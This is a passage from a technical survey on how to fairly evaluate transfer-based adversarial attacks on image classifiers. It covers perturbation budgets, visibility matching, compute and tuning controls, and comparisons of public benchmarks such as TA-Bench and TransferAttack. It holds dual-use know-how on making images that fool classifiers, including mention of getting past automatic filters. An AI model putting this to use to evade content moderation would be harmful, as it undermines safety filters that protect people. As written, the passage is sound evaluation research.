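- **Random signs.** Add or subtract ε at random for every colour value. This shows how many errors a perturbation of the largest permitted size causes without any gradient. The noise is very fine-grained, though, so a resize or a blur removes more of it than of a smooth perturbation.
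- **A shuffled perturbation.** Move the attack's changes to random positions in the image. This keeps their sizes, including any that fall short of ε, but destroys the spatial pattern.
- **Another image's perturbation.** Add a perturbation that the attack made for a different picture. This keeps the smoothness as well as the size. Generators such as CDA may still score highly because they add similar patterns to every image, and those patterns can be adversarial in their own right.
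- **The reversed perturbation.** Subtract the attack's changes instead of adding them. The size and smoothness stay the same but, to a first approximation, the surrogate's loss now falls instead of rising.

The evaluator should clip every control to valid pixel values and then check its RMS change again, because clipping can alter it.

Suppose an attack fools the victim on 60% of images and the reversed perturbation fools it on 5%. The direction of the perturbation then accounts for most of the success. If the reversed perturbation instead fools the victim on 45% of images, most of the apparent transfer could come from damage to the image. The difference between the two rates is only a net figure, so the evaluator should also compare the results image by image.

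A control can also show whether a smaller budget is necessary. If random-sign and reversed perturbations cause hardly any errors at 16/255, the objection that perturbations this large simply damage the image is weak for that victim and attack. If they cause many errors, the evaluator can lower ε until they don't, rather than assume that 4/255 suits every model.

### Comparing attacks at equal visibility

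Testing at several values of ε shows whether a ranking of attacks is stable, but two attacks can still differ in visibility at the same ε. The evaluator can plot each attack's success rate against its average LPIPS, PSNR or another measure of visibility, with one point for each ε. If one attack's curve is higher throughout, that attack succeeds more often at any given measured visibility. If the curves cross, the better attack depends on how visible the perturbation is allowed to be.

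Zhao and colleagues' results at two budgets allow a rough version of this comparison:

| Attack and budget | PSNR | LPIPS | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 16/255 | 28.1 | 0.175 | 79.6% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| DI, 16/255 | 28.0 | 0.176 | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| DI, 8/255 | 33.4 | 0.062 | 91.6% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| GAPF, 8/255 | 30.8 | 0.095 | 93.5% | 49.2% | 22.9% |

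At half of PGD's budget, DI does better on two of these victims and almost as well on the third, and its perturbation is much less visible. This is stronger evidence for DI than its lead at equal ε.

Comparing attacks at equal visibility can also reverse their ranking. At ε = 8/255, GAPF beats DI on all three victims, but its LPIPS is about 50% higher. Interpolating linearly between DI's two points gives it success rates of roughly 94% on DenseNet-121, 53% on Inception v3 and 25% on ViT-B/16 at GAPF's LPIPS of 0.095. At that LPIPS, the two attacks are nearly level on DenseNet-121, and DI leads by a few percentage points on the other two victims. This is only an estimate, since the true curve may bend and the group trained GAPF against ResNet-152 but ran DI on ResNet-50. Checking it would require running DI at about ε = 10/255.

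To match attacks properly, the evaluator picks a target, such as an average LPIPS of 0.1, finds the ε at which each attack reaches it on a separate set of images, and then runs each attack at that ε on the test images. Iterative attacks need a fresh run at each ε, because shrinking a finished perturbation doesn't give the one the attack would have found with a smaller ε. An average can also hide very visible perturbations on individual images, so it helps to report the spread or to match the attacks image by image.

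Wang, Zheng and colleagues, for example, matched visibility when testing attacks on purifiers, defences that try to remove a perturbation before the classifier sees the image. One of their baselines, DiffBreak, limits LPIPS instead of the $L_\infty$ norm. They set that limit to 0.0258, the LPIPS of their own attack, PGDTransfer, at ε = 4/255. PGDTransfer succeeded 80.4% of the time on average and DiffBreak 58.1%. This is fairer than giving DiffBreak an arbitrary limit, but if 0.0258 is PGDTransfer's average, some of its images exceed the limit applied to every DiffBreak image. The comparison also covers only one level of visibility, and the attacks could rank differently under another measure.

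### Are large budgets realistic?

Researchers who use 16/255 have good reasons. Zhao and colleagues note that black-box attacks normally need larger perturbations than white-box attacks. At 4/255, many attacks would score close to zero on hard victims, making it difficult to tell which attack is better. The perturbation also doesn't need to be invisible. Someone who uploads a picture to get past an automatic filter may not care about some grain, especially if nobody has the original to compare it with. Other researchers have studied changes that are plainly visible but don't arouse suspicion.

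But an attacker who doesn't need to hide the change also has no reason to stay within 16/255. They could blur the image, crop it, cover part of it or change its colours. If a simple edit gets past the filter as often as the adversarial image does, the gradient attack adds little to the threat. An evaluator who justifies a large budget this way should test such edits too, and should check that the picture still serves the attacker's purpose. If people must not notice the change, the evaluator needs a user study that gives participants the viewing time and screen size a real moderator would have, and that mixes in unaltered images.

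A large budget is acceptable for ranking attacks if the order also holds at smaller budgets and at equal visibility. The right budget for estimating a threat depends on who will see the image and what they will do if it looks odd. Readers can find the budget that fits their case if a paper reports a curve of success rates from 4/255 to 16/255, with the RMS change and a noise control at each point, instead of a single rate at 16/255.

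## Giving every attack the same compute and settings

An attack can also outscore its rivals by computing more gradients for each image. A gradient evaluation is one backward pass through a surrogate. If an attack takes $T$ steps and at each step averages the gradient over $m$ copies of the image on each of $K$ surrogates, it needs

$$C = T\,m\,K$$

gradient evaluations per image. On one surrogate, ten steps with one copy per step cost 10 evaluations, and ten steps with 20 copies per step cost 200. A paper could describe either attack as running for ten iterations.

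| Attack and source of the settings | Steps | Gradients per step | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, Wang and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| I-FGSM, Li and colleagues | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| DI, TI, SI, VT and Admix, Zhao and colleagues | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| VT, Li and colleagues | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

Wang and colleagues fix the number of steps at ten for untargeted attacks, but the number of gradients per step varies. Excluding the surrogate, the average success rate is 33.1% for MI-FGSM, which computes one gradient per step, and 38.3% for IE-FGSM, which computes two. It is 48.8% for VMI-FGSM, which adds variance tuning to momentum and normally computes about 20. The success rate rises with compute across the three attacks, so these results don't show how much of VMI-FGSM's lead comes from variance tuning itself.

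### Matched baselines for VT, IR and TAIG

Li and colleagues tested this by building a plain baseline attack for each of three more elaborate ones. Each baseline averages gradients over the same kind of augmented copies as the attack it matches and uses the same number of backward passes per step, but leaves out the attack's own idea.

- **VT** takes 20 backward passes per step, at noisy points near the image, to compute its correction. Its baseline averages the gradients of copies with uniform noise.
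- **IR** computes its penalty on interactions by dropping random patches of the perturbation. Its baseline also drops patches and averages the gradients, but has no interaction term. In TA-Bench, patch dropping divides the perturbation into a 16 × 16 grid and removes half the patches at random.
- **TAIG** uses integrated gradients, which combine gradients from a series of scaled versions of the image. Its baseline averages gradients over copies with scaled pixel values and uniform noise.

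Averaged over ten surrogates, each of the three baselines lowered victim accuracy more than the attack it was built to match, both at ε = 8/255 and under the $L_2$ budget of 5. Li and colleagues plot these averages but leave the three attacks out of their tables, so the size of the difference is harder to read than its direction. They conclude that augmentation and averaging may account for most of what the three attacks achieve.

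For VT, the algebra makes the result unsurprising. Wang and colleagues write the correction as the mean gradient around the image minus the gradient at the image itself:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[\nabla \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y)] - \nabla \mathcal{L}(f(x), y).$$

The attack then adds $V(x_t)$ to the gradient at $x_t$. The two copies of that gradient cancel, leaving

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y) + V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[\nabla \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y)],$$

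which is the average over noisy copies that the baseline uses. The original attack takes $V$ from the previous step, so there the cancellation is only approximate.

Noise also helps a little without averaging. In TA-Bench, with no extra gradient evaluations, adding uniform noise to a single copy per step raises I-FGSM's average success rate from 8.4% to 10.7%, and scaling the pixel values of a single copy raises it to 11.7%.

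The match may not be exact for VT. Li and colleagues kept VT's original settings, in which the noise reaches 1.5ε, while the noise augmentation in TA-Bench reaches only ε. If the baseline used the smaller range, part of its advantage could come from the noise level. Running both at several noise levels would show whether it does.

### DI against its successors

Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison among input augmentation attacks. The papers that introduced SI, VT and Admix used several copies of the image per step but compared their attacks with DI and TI at one copy. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, VT with 20 copies succeeds on 68.62% of images, compared with 65.38% for DI with one copy. When DI also uses 20 copies, it succeeds on 76.46%, 7.8 points more than VT.

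For their main comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave all five attacks five copies and 50 steps at ε = 16/255. These are the success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Year | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 2019 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| TI | 2019 | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| SI | 2020 | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
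| VT | 2021 | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Admix | 2021 | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

DI, the earliest of the five, has the highest rate on all four victims, and it also leads on all four at ε = 8/255. Its one-point lead over VT on ViT-B/16 could be chance, since the margin of error for two separate samples of 5,000 images would be about 1.9 points. Its other leads over VT are too large for sampling error to explain. In the 2022 version of the study, DI and TI were ahead at every setting tested (one, five and 20 copies).

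The comparison isolates each attack's central technique, so it doesn't always test the attack as published. For example, Admix normally includes SI's pixel scaling, but Zhao and colleagues apparently ran only its mixing step. DI's lead also doesn't hold against every defence. Against DiffPure, which tries to remove the perturbation with a diffusion model, VT succeeds on 19.1% of images and DI on 16.1%.

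Zhao and colleagues explain the ranking by input diversity, which they measure as the average change that an augmentation causes in the logit of the predicted class. DI scores 0.23, TI 0.0017, SI 0.00039, VT 0.000091 and Admix −0.035. These scores fit DI's first place and Admix's last, but VT beats SI on all four victims despite its lower score. TI's score is less than a hundredth of DI's, although its success rates are not far behind. The negative score for Admix suggests that the measure is a signed average, in which increases and decreases cancel. An average of absolute changes would test the explanation better.

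### How many steps to run

Giving every attack the same number of steps can still be unfair, because attacks converge at different speeds. Zhao and colleagues ran three momentum attacks, MI-FGSM, NI and PI, for up to 100 steps. NI computes its gradient at a point ahead of the current image, and PI looks ahead using only the latest gradient. All three converged within ten steps, and more steps sometimes lowered their transfer rates. The same decline occurred against a vision transformer and against PubDef, a defence trained against transfer attacks. NI beat MI-FGSM only in the early steps, so their ranking depends on when the evaluator stops them.

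Other families were still improving after ten steps, so Zhao and colleagues used ten steps for the momentum attacks and 50 for the other iterative attacks. Limiting every attack to ten steps would have stopped many too early, and running every attack for 50 would have made some momentum attacks look worse. Ten steps may still be enough in Wang and colleagues' untargeted tests, where most attacks outside the gradient-based family also use momentum and so probably converge faster.

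The best number of steps can also depend on the victim. *LGV* (2022) introduces an attack that fine-tunes the surrogate at a high learning rate and collects several sets of weights along the way. With plain I-FGSM on the original surrogate, the success rate peaked at around 50 steps for every victim. On the LGV surrogate, it also peaked at around 50 steps for victims from the ResNet family, but it was already falling by then for Inception v1 and v3. The paper used 50 steps for both surrogates, which favoured the baseline.

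Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting transfer against the number of steps, which shows whether an attack was still improving or had started to decline when the evaluator stopped it. If the step size is fixed, one long run gives the whole curve, because the evaluator can save the image at each checkpoint and test it on the victims. If the step size is ε/$T$, as it often is, each $T$ needs a separate run. The two methods can also give different curves. At ε = 16/255, an attack with a fixed step of 1.6 grey levels can reach the edge of the budget in ten steps, which leaves 40 steps of a 50-step run to move around inside it. With a step size of ε/$T$, the attack needs all 50 steps to reach the edge.

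The evaluator should also choose the stopping point on separate images and victims, then report the result at that point rather than at the curve's highest point. An attacker can't see the victim's curve, so they wouldn't know to stop at its highest point.

### Targeted attacks judged too early

Stopping early harms targeted attacks more. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argued that researchers had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer because they ran simple attacks for too few steps. The leading methods at the time trained one or more models for each target class on additional data. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that simple iterative attacks could achieve surprisingly strong targeted transfer without this training if they ran until they converged.

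They also proposed a simpler loss. If $Z_t(x')$ is the surrogate's logit for the target class, the attacker minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = -Z_t(x').$$

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the surrogate's probability for the target class approaches 1. The target logit has no upper limit, so later steps can keep raising it. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the logit loss improved targeted transfer by a large margin and made the simple attacks competitive with the state of the art.

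*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) gives success rates after 20, 100 and 300 steps for this attack, which combines the logit loss with DI, TI and momentum. It uses the 1,000-image ImageNet-compatible set and averages each rate over five runs. The four convolutional networks give twelve pairs of surrogate and victim, and the averages in the table are recomputed from the twelve published rates.

| Surrogate–victim pairs | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
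|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with the highest success | 31.4% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 8.4% | 19.5% | 22.4% |
| Pair with the lowest success | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Stopping at 20 steps would have measured less than half of the success rate the attack can reach. Most of the improvement comes by step 100, although every pair of models improves further after that. But more steps don't make up for a poor surrogate. Eight of the twelve success rates are still below 14% after 300 steps, so the claim that simple targeted attacks transfer well holds for only some pairs.

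Targeted attacks can also benefit from extra steps when their untargeted versions don't. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, PI eventually reached an average targeted success rate of 9.4%, while MI-FGSM and NI stayed below 3% and declined with more steps. Wang and colleagues now use 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones, so an evaluator shouldn't reuse the step count from one for the other.

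### Who tunes the baseline

A researcher who proposes an attack usually tries many settings for it but runs older attacks at their published defaults. If the new attack has three settings and the researcher tests every combination of five values for each, it gets 125 trials while each older attack gets one. Some of the new attack's lead may then come from the extra tuning.

Older default settings can also be wrong for the new test. Li and colleagues used 500 validation images to choose the middle layer for many feature-level attacks, separately for each surrogate. On ViT-B, the best layer for FIA was the second when it ran on plain I-FGSM and the twelfth when they added several augmentations. An evaluator who tuned FIA on plain I-FGSM and kept the second layer after adding the augmentations would have underestimated the attack.

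TA-Bench didn't tune every attack. Li and colleagues chose the layer for seven methods and the scaling factor for SGM, but kept the original settings for seven others, including VT, IR and TAIG. One of the untuned methods, FDA, did worse than plain I-FGSM: average victim accuracy was 94.7% under FDA and 91.6% under I-FGSM. Tuning FDA would have shown whether it is a weak attack or its original settings don't suit these surrogates.

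The 500 validation images are separate from the 5,000 test images, which matters even if all the settings are equally good. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points on 500 images. If twelve equally good settings had independent errors of that size, the highest-scoring one would look about 3.6 points better than it is. The inflation is smaller when all the settings are tested on the same images, because their errors are less independent. Testing the chosen setting on new images removes the inflation.

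To compare attacks fairly, the evaluator should give each one the same number of tuning trials on the same validation images and victims. The baseline's trials should cover its step size, number of steps, number of copies and momentum, as well as any setting its inventors named. The evaluator should publish the ranges searched and the values chosen, because attacks with the same name can differ. For example, TI shifts the image by up to two pixels in Zhao and colleagues' tests and up to three in TA-Bench.

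### When extra compute is worth having

Someone who proposes a compute-heavy attack could object that equal compute is the wrong standard because attackers have plenty of compute. A modern graphics card can do 2,000 backward passes through a ResNet-50 within a minute or so, which is a short time to spend on an image that works. Plain I-FGSM can't make use of those passes, since averaging the gradients of 20 identical copies gives the same gradient as one copy, and running more steps may not help. A method that turns extra compute into better transfer is therefore useful.

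This is a good argument for comparing an attack with more than I-FGSM at ten steps, but it doesn't justify VT, IR or TAIG, because their baselines also gain transferability from extra compute, and gain more. A new idea has to improve on the simplest way of using the same compute, such as averaging gradients over random copies, which works for almost any attack.

A curve of success against cost would settle most of these disputes. For each budget of $C$ gradient evaluations on one surrogate, the evaluator finds the best split between steps and copies:

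$$S(C) = \max_{T m \le C} s(T, m),$$

where $s(T, m)$ is the success rate with $T$ steps and $m$ copies. The split matters because 200 evaluations could mean ten steps with 20 copies or 200 steps with one, and a momentum attack may do much worse with the second. As with the stopping point, the evaluator should choose the split on separate images and victims.

If the new attack's curve is higher at every budget, it makes better use of compute. If its curve is lower at 10 evaluations but higher at 1,000, the attack is a poor choice for quick tests but a good one for estimating a threat. If the curves meet at high budgets, the new attack only saves time. Zhao and colleagues report three results that can be compared this way. At an equal number of steps, VT with 20 copies uses twenty times as much compute as DI with one copy and scores 3.2 points higher, while DI with 20 copies scores 11.1 points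 higher than DI with one.

Most curves should flatten eventually. If the copies are independent, the random error in an average of $m$ gradients falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Going from one copy to 20 cuts the error by a factor of 4.5, but going from 20 to 40 cuts it by a factor of only 1.4. A test at one low budget is therefore weak evidence of which of two attacks will be ahead once both have levelled off.

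Counting gradient evaluations misses some of an attack's compute and running time. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) introduces SU, which makes the features of a cropped part of the image resemble those of the whole. SU needs two forward passes per step, compared with at least five for SI, Admix and EMI (a momentum attack that averages gradients at several points). The paper gives running times of 2.3 seconds for SU and 2.6 for ODI, which renders the image onto 3D objects before computing a gradient. A gradient count omits that rendering time. Copies of an image can run together in one batch, but steps must run in sequence, so ten steps with 20 copies usually finish sooner than 200 steps with one copy.

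Training compute needs separate treatment because the attacker trains the surrogate only once. If training takes $F$ evaluations and each image then takes $c$, the average over $n$ images is $F/n + c$ evaluations per image. LGV fine-tunes its surrogate for ten epochs, which on ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images means about 12.8 million backward passes. That is 12,800 per image over 1,000 images, but only about 13 over a million. *LGV* calls this low because it is less than 7.7% of the compute needed to train the original network, which is a reasonable comparison for someone who has already trained one. An attacker who downloads a surrogate and wants to alter a single photograph would do better to use a few thousand evaluations on copies and steps first.

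## What the public benchmarks hold fixed

Public benchmarks supply the code, the models and often the other settings, so a researcher can test a new attack without making all these choices alone. Each of the four large evaluations discussed so far comes with a benchmark. Li and colleagues released TA-Bench in 2023, and Yu and colleagues released an unnamed benchmark the same year. Zhao and colleagues call theirs TransferAttackEval and revised its paper between 2022 and 2025. Wang and colleagues published TransferAttack with their 2026 review.

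There are three other benchmarks. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes TAA-Bench, a small collection of attacks and models. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) covers both transfer attacks and attacks that query the victim. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that use several surrogates and then refine the image with a few queries. BlackboxBench and TransferBench use both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

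A dash in the table marks a setting that the benchmark's main description doesn't state.

| Benchmark | Images and filter | Budget and steps | Surrogates | Victims | Victim's input | Score | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA-Bench, Li and colleagues | 5,000 that all victims classify correctly | 8/255, or $L_2$ of 5; 100 steps | 10 | the other 9, plus 15 held out | official resize and crop | victim accuracy | over 30 |
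| TransferAttackEval, Zhao and colleagues | 5,000 that four convolutional networks classify correctly | 16/255, also 8/255; 10 or 50 steps | ResNet-50; three more in some tests | 4 models, 11 defences | no preprocessing, except as a defence | misclassification rate | 23 |
| Yu and colleagues | 5,000 that all surrogates classify correctly | 16/255; 40 steps | 7 | 18 | resized to the model's input size | fooling rate, three panel scores | 12 |
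| TAA-Bench, Jin and colleagues | user's choice | user's choice | any of 10 models | any of the same 10 | – | any wrong label counts | 10 |
| BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 ImageNet-compatible, 10,000 CIFAR-10; no filter stated | $L_\infty$ and $L_2$; steps – | 5 on ImageNet, 4 on CIFAR-10 | 17 on ImageNet, 9 on CIFAR-10 | – | success rate averaged over victims | 30 transfer, 29 query |
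| TransferBench, Brau and colleagues | ImageNet and CIFAR-10; filter – | norm, ε and query limit set for each scenario | ensembles set for each scenario | 11, of which 8 on ImageNet | – | success rate, queries per success | 15 |
| TransferAttack, Wang and colleagues | 1,000 ImageNet-compatible; no filter stated | 16/255; 10 steps, or 300 if targeted | ResNet-50 by default | 8 models including the surrogate, 5 defences | 224-pixel image | misclassification rate | over 100 |

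### What the table leaves out

TAA-Bench is closer to a toolkit than a benchmark. The user sets the models and the attack's settings in a configuration file. Jin and colleagues report no results of their own and prescribe no images, ε or number of steps, so two papers could both use TAA-Bench and share only the code. Jin and colleagues' description of I-FGSM also allows two stopping rules, a fixed number of steps or the first misclassification. Stopping at the first misclassification leaves the image just past the surrogate's decision boundary, where it will probably transfer worse, so a paper should state which rule it used.

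BlackboxBench covers the widest range of goals and norms. Zheng and colleagues run targeted and untargeted transfer attacks under both norms, for a total of 13,332 evaluations. But they define success in two ways. Their definition of an untargeted attack requires the victim to give a label other than the true one, while their formula for transferability counts images whose predicted label changes. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the first definition gives 44.0%. The second gives between 26.0% and 45.0%, because it counts the 250 new errors, the ten old errors that the attack corrected, and any of the 190 remaining old errors that moved to a different wrong label. Anyone who adds results to their leaderboard should check which definition the code applies.

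TransferBench varies the relation between the surrogates and the victim. In the poster by Brau and colleagues, the homogeneous scenarios use surrogates from the victim's own family, the heterogeneous ones use surrogates from other families, and the robust ones use a victim trained to resist attacks. This matters because the eight ensemble attacks they compare originally used from 3 to 20 surrogates, according to their slides. The number of scenarios is unclear. The abstract of *TransferBench* gives 17, while the project page gives 16 in its text and 6 in its summary, perhaps because the summary counts three types on each of two datasets. A TransferBench success rate is therefore meaningful only if the scenario is named.

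In TransferAttackEval, Zhao and colleagues call their baseline PGD, but their formula has no random start, which makes it I-FGSM. A reader who compares this "PGD" with the PGD in another benchmark may be comparing two slightly different attacks.

### Why TA-Bench and TransferAttack rates can't be compared

TA-Bench and TransferAttack both include plain I-FGSM with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The average error rate is 12.2% in TA-Bench and 21.7% in TransferAttack, leaving out the surrogate. Nearly every setting that could affect the result is different:

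- The budget is twice as large in TransferAttack, which should raise its rate.
- TransferAttack has no filter like TA-Bench's, so its rate may include errors from before the attack.
- TA-Bench resizes and crops the image for each victim, while TransferAttack uses 224-pixel images throughout.
- The victims are different. TransferAttack's average includes five defences, and without them its rate is 19.6%.
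- TA-Bench takes 100 steps of one grey level and TransferAttack takes ten steps of 1.6, which helps some attacks and hurts others.

Subtracting the accuracy TA-Bench reports from 100% puts both results in the same units but corrects none of these differences. No fixed correction works for the budget, because lowering ε from 16/255 to 8/255 reduces some attacks' success rates more than others'.

The same name can also refer to different attacks. Wang and colleagues add MI-FGSM's momentum by default to input transformations, new loss functions, changes to the surrogate and ensembles. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues run attacks that modify the gradient computation on two optimization back-ends, each a set of update rule and augmentations to which the attack is added. One is plain I-FGSM, and the other combines four input augmentations with PI. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, SGM has an average error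 rate of 27.4% on the plain back-end and 68.0% on the combined one, so a citation of SGM's result in TA-Bench is ambiguous unless it names the back-end.

Rankings are easier to compare across the two benchmarks than success rates are. If attack A beats attack B in both, under quite different conditions, that is better evidence for A than a larger lead in one. If the order changes, the researcher can alter one setting at a time to find the cause, starting with the budget or the back-end.

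To compare the success rates of two attacks, a researcher has to run both in the same benchmark, and the compute this takes depends heavily on the benchmark. An attack that computes one gradient per step needs 10,000 gradient evaluations for TransferAttack's untargeted test (1,000 images × 10 steps), but 5 million for TA-Bench (5,000 images × 100 steps × 10 surrogates). With 20 gradients per step, the totals are 200,000 and 100 million. TransferAttack is therefore practical for a first test of many ideas, and a researcher could save TA-Bench for the few that look promising.

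### Which benchmark suits which question

TransferAttackEval is the best designed benchmark for testing whether a new attack is better than others of its family. It compares input augmentations at the same number of copies and steps, feature-level attacks at the same layer, and generators with the same training limit. TransferAttack has many more attacks in each family, so it is better for finding the strongest existing attack to compare against. But it equalizes only the number of steps, so the researcher should then rerun the leading attacks at equal compute.

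TA-Bench has a strong back-end that can show whether a new idea still helps when an attacker already combines several augmentations, and Li and colleagues recommend testing new ideas on it. BlackboxBench is better for trying particular pairs of attacks, because its code splits each attack into separate blocks for transforming the image, computing the gradient and choosing the update direction. Zheng and colleagues used this design to build 98 pairs from 15 attacks. TransferAttack's comparisons leave out combinations across categories.

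TA-Bench is the best starting point among the seven benchmarks for estimating the threat from a strong attacker, because it tries ten surrogates, reports the best one and applies each victim's own preprocessing. However, its fixed ε of 8/255 may be wrong for the system in question, and its main scores are for untargeted attacks. BlackboxBench adds targeted attacks and has three adversarially trained victims on ImageNet. TransferAttackEval has the most defences, but almost all its results against them come from a single surrogate.

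Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, argue that researchers have mostly tested black-box attacks on weak defences, and that conclusions from those tests don't hold on more robust models. To estimate the threat to a robust model, an evaluator should therefore add models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, to whichever benchmark they choose. Many defences in a panel don't help much if they are all easy to break. For example, four of TAA-Bench's ten models are adversarially trained, but all four are Inception or Inception-ResNet models.

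**Does an ensemble attack work, and do its queries help?** TransferBench is the only one of the seven built around this question. Brau and colleagues include baselines that never query the victim, such as a plain average over the surrogates, so a researcher can separate the benefit of queries from the benefit of having several surrogates. TransferAttack has a separate category for ensembles without queries.

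Yu and colleagues' benchmark has the narrower aim of testing whether an attack that works on convolutional networks also works on other architectures. TAA-Bench is most useful for rerunning older attacks on the Inception and ResNet models used in the original papers.

### Maintenance and coverage

Most of these benchmarks cover attacks only up to about the year their original paper was published. The newest attacks in TA-Bench, TransferAttackEval and BlackboxBench date from 2023, and the newest in Yu and colleagues' benchmark from 2022. TAA-Bench has one from 2024. TransferBench's eight ensemble attacks date from 2019 to 2025. TransferAttack has the largest collection and the most recent paper, so it is the most likely to include a newer attack.

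Several groups said they would keep their benchmarks up to date. Yu and colleagues promised to maintain theirs and add models and attacks, naming vision-language models as a gap, and Jin and colleagues planned continuous expansion. These promises are weak evidence of maintenance, especially since students often write such code and then move on. In March 2026, TransferBench's project page listed only one update, the paper's acceptance at NeurIPS in September 2025, though the repository may be active even when the page doesn't change. Before choosing a benchmark, a researcher should check the repository's latest changes and open bug reports, and try to reproduce one published number.

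Some of the benchmarks are easy to extend. To add an attack to TransferBench, the user writes one function that takes the victim, the surrogates, the images, the norm, ε and the query limit, and Brau and colleagues' code runs it on the chosen scenario. BlackboxBench requires only the new attack's core function. Li and colleagues take their models from timm, a public library of image classifiers, so adding another timm model takes little work.

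But a model's name doesn't fix its weights, so someone who installs TA-Bench with a newer version of timm could attack different models without noticing. Some of the 5,000 images might then fail the filter, so a paper should report clean accuracy even when the filter is supposed to make it 100%.

### What the benchmarks leave open

None of the seven benchmarks lists a common limit on gradient evaluations. TransferBench equalizes the number of queries to the victim, but an attack could stay within that limit and still compute many more gradients on the surrogates than other attacks.

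Two of the groups measured how much their results vary, one across repeated runs and the other across sets of images. Zhao and colleagues ran each of 23 attacks five times on 1,000 images. The 16 deterministic attacks gave identical results each time, so the images must have been the same in every run. The other seven had standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, which therefore reflect only the randomness in the attacks. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one per class, and concluded that such a set is diverse enough to rank attacks reliably. However, their main transfer results use the separate ImageNet-compatible set. A benchmark could measure both kinds of variation by running each random attack with several seeds on several sets of images.

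The benchmarks also do not fix how visible the perturbations may be. TransferAttackEval reports five measures of visibility alongside the success rate, but does not require attacks to meet the same limit on them. The other benchmarks rely on the norm budget. None of the seven benchmark descriptions requires users to save the images as 8-bit files before testing them, although Wang and colleagues recommend it.

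Tuning is harder to control because the test images are public. Li and colleagues publish the filenames of theirs, and Zheng and colleagues trace the ImageNet-compatible set to the 2017 contest, so anyone can reproduce a result on the same images or adjust an attack until it does well on them. TA-Bench's 500 validation images and 15 held-out victims reduce this problem for the methods that Li and colleagues tuned themselves, but once the held-out models are public, later researchers can tune on those too. The contest's organizers avoided this by keeping the final images secret. A reader can check more easily by drawing new images with the same filter, adding a victim that the benchmark doesn't include, and seeing whether the new attack still leads.

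## Which published gains survived re-evaluation

Papers that introduce an attack usually report a gain over earlier attacks. Two groups have tested many of these gains under common settings. Li and colleagues added published ideas to a strong combination of augmentations and found that several stopped helping or made the attack weaker. Wang and colleagues ran over 100 attacks with the same images and budget, and some of the newer ones scored no higher than MI-FGSM, from 2017.

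### Searching for a stronger back-end

Authors who propose a new loss or a new surrogate often test it on plain I-FGSM. An attacker has no reason to use such a weak back-end, so Li and colleagues looked for the best combination of existing augmentations and update rules. They chose from:

- uniform noise added to the image (UN);
- random removal of patches of the perturbation (DP);
- the resizing and padding of DI, and the shifts of TI;
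- SI's pixel scaling, Admix (which includes SI), or neither;
- the momentum rules MI, NI and PI, or no momentum;
- a start at the original image, as in I-FGSM, or at a random point, as in PGD.

These choices allow 384 combinations. The group ran the attacks from all ten surrogates at ε = 8/255, with default settings. Each step used one augmented copy, so a 100-step run required 100 gradient evaluations for every combination.

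The best combination, UN-DP-DI²-TI-PI-FGSM, reduced average victim accuracy to 42.42%, compared with 91.58% for I-FGSM, without extra gradient computations. Most of the drop came from the augmentations. Momentum without augmentation reduced accuracy only to about 87.6%, and replacing PI with NI or MI in the best combination changed the result by at most 0.04 percentage points.

Adding augmentations usually strengthened the attack, but adding SI to the best combination raised average accuracy under attack to about 43%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.11%. Li and colleagues suggest that scaling and patch removal together distort the image too much. The effect of SI varies widely between surrogates. Adding it weakens the attack from ResNet-50, raising accuracy from 35.70% to 42.92%, but strengthens the attack from EfficientNetV2-M, lowering accuracy from 52.98% to 44.00%. The combination that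 is best on average is therefore not the strongest for every surrogate. A new method that improves this combination on EfficientNetV2-M should also have to beat the improvement from adding SI.

### Adding published ideas to the combined back-end

Among the methods that change the loss or the gradient computation, NAA improved I-FGSM the most. It estimates how much each neuron in a middle layer contributes to the prediction and suppresses the important ones. On I-FGSM, it lowered average accuracy over ten surrogates from 91.58% to 72.65%, a gain of about 19 points. That gain disappeared on the combined back-end, where accuracy was 42.42% without NAA and 42.60% with it. ILA++, which also works on a middle layer, kept only 0.9 points of its 11.7-point gain. FIA gained 11.5 points on I-FGSM but made the combined back-end 11.7 points worse.

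One plausible reason is that these methods and the augmentations both make the perturbation less dependent on the details of one surrogate. A method can therefore add a lot to a weak attack but nothing to one that already has four augmentations.

The table gives the victim models' average accuracy on adversarial images made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate at ε = 8/255. MoreBayesian fine-tunes the surrogate, then samples sets of weights from an approximate distribution around the fine-tuned weights. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that following its gradient moves an image away from the distribution of real images in the image's class.

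| Method added | On I-FGSM | On the combined back-end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| MoreBayesian | 63.40% | 27.09% |
| LGV | 74.84% | 31.82% |
| SGM | 72.56% | 31.97% |
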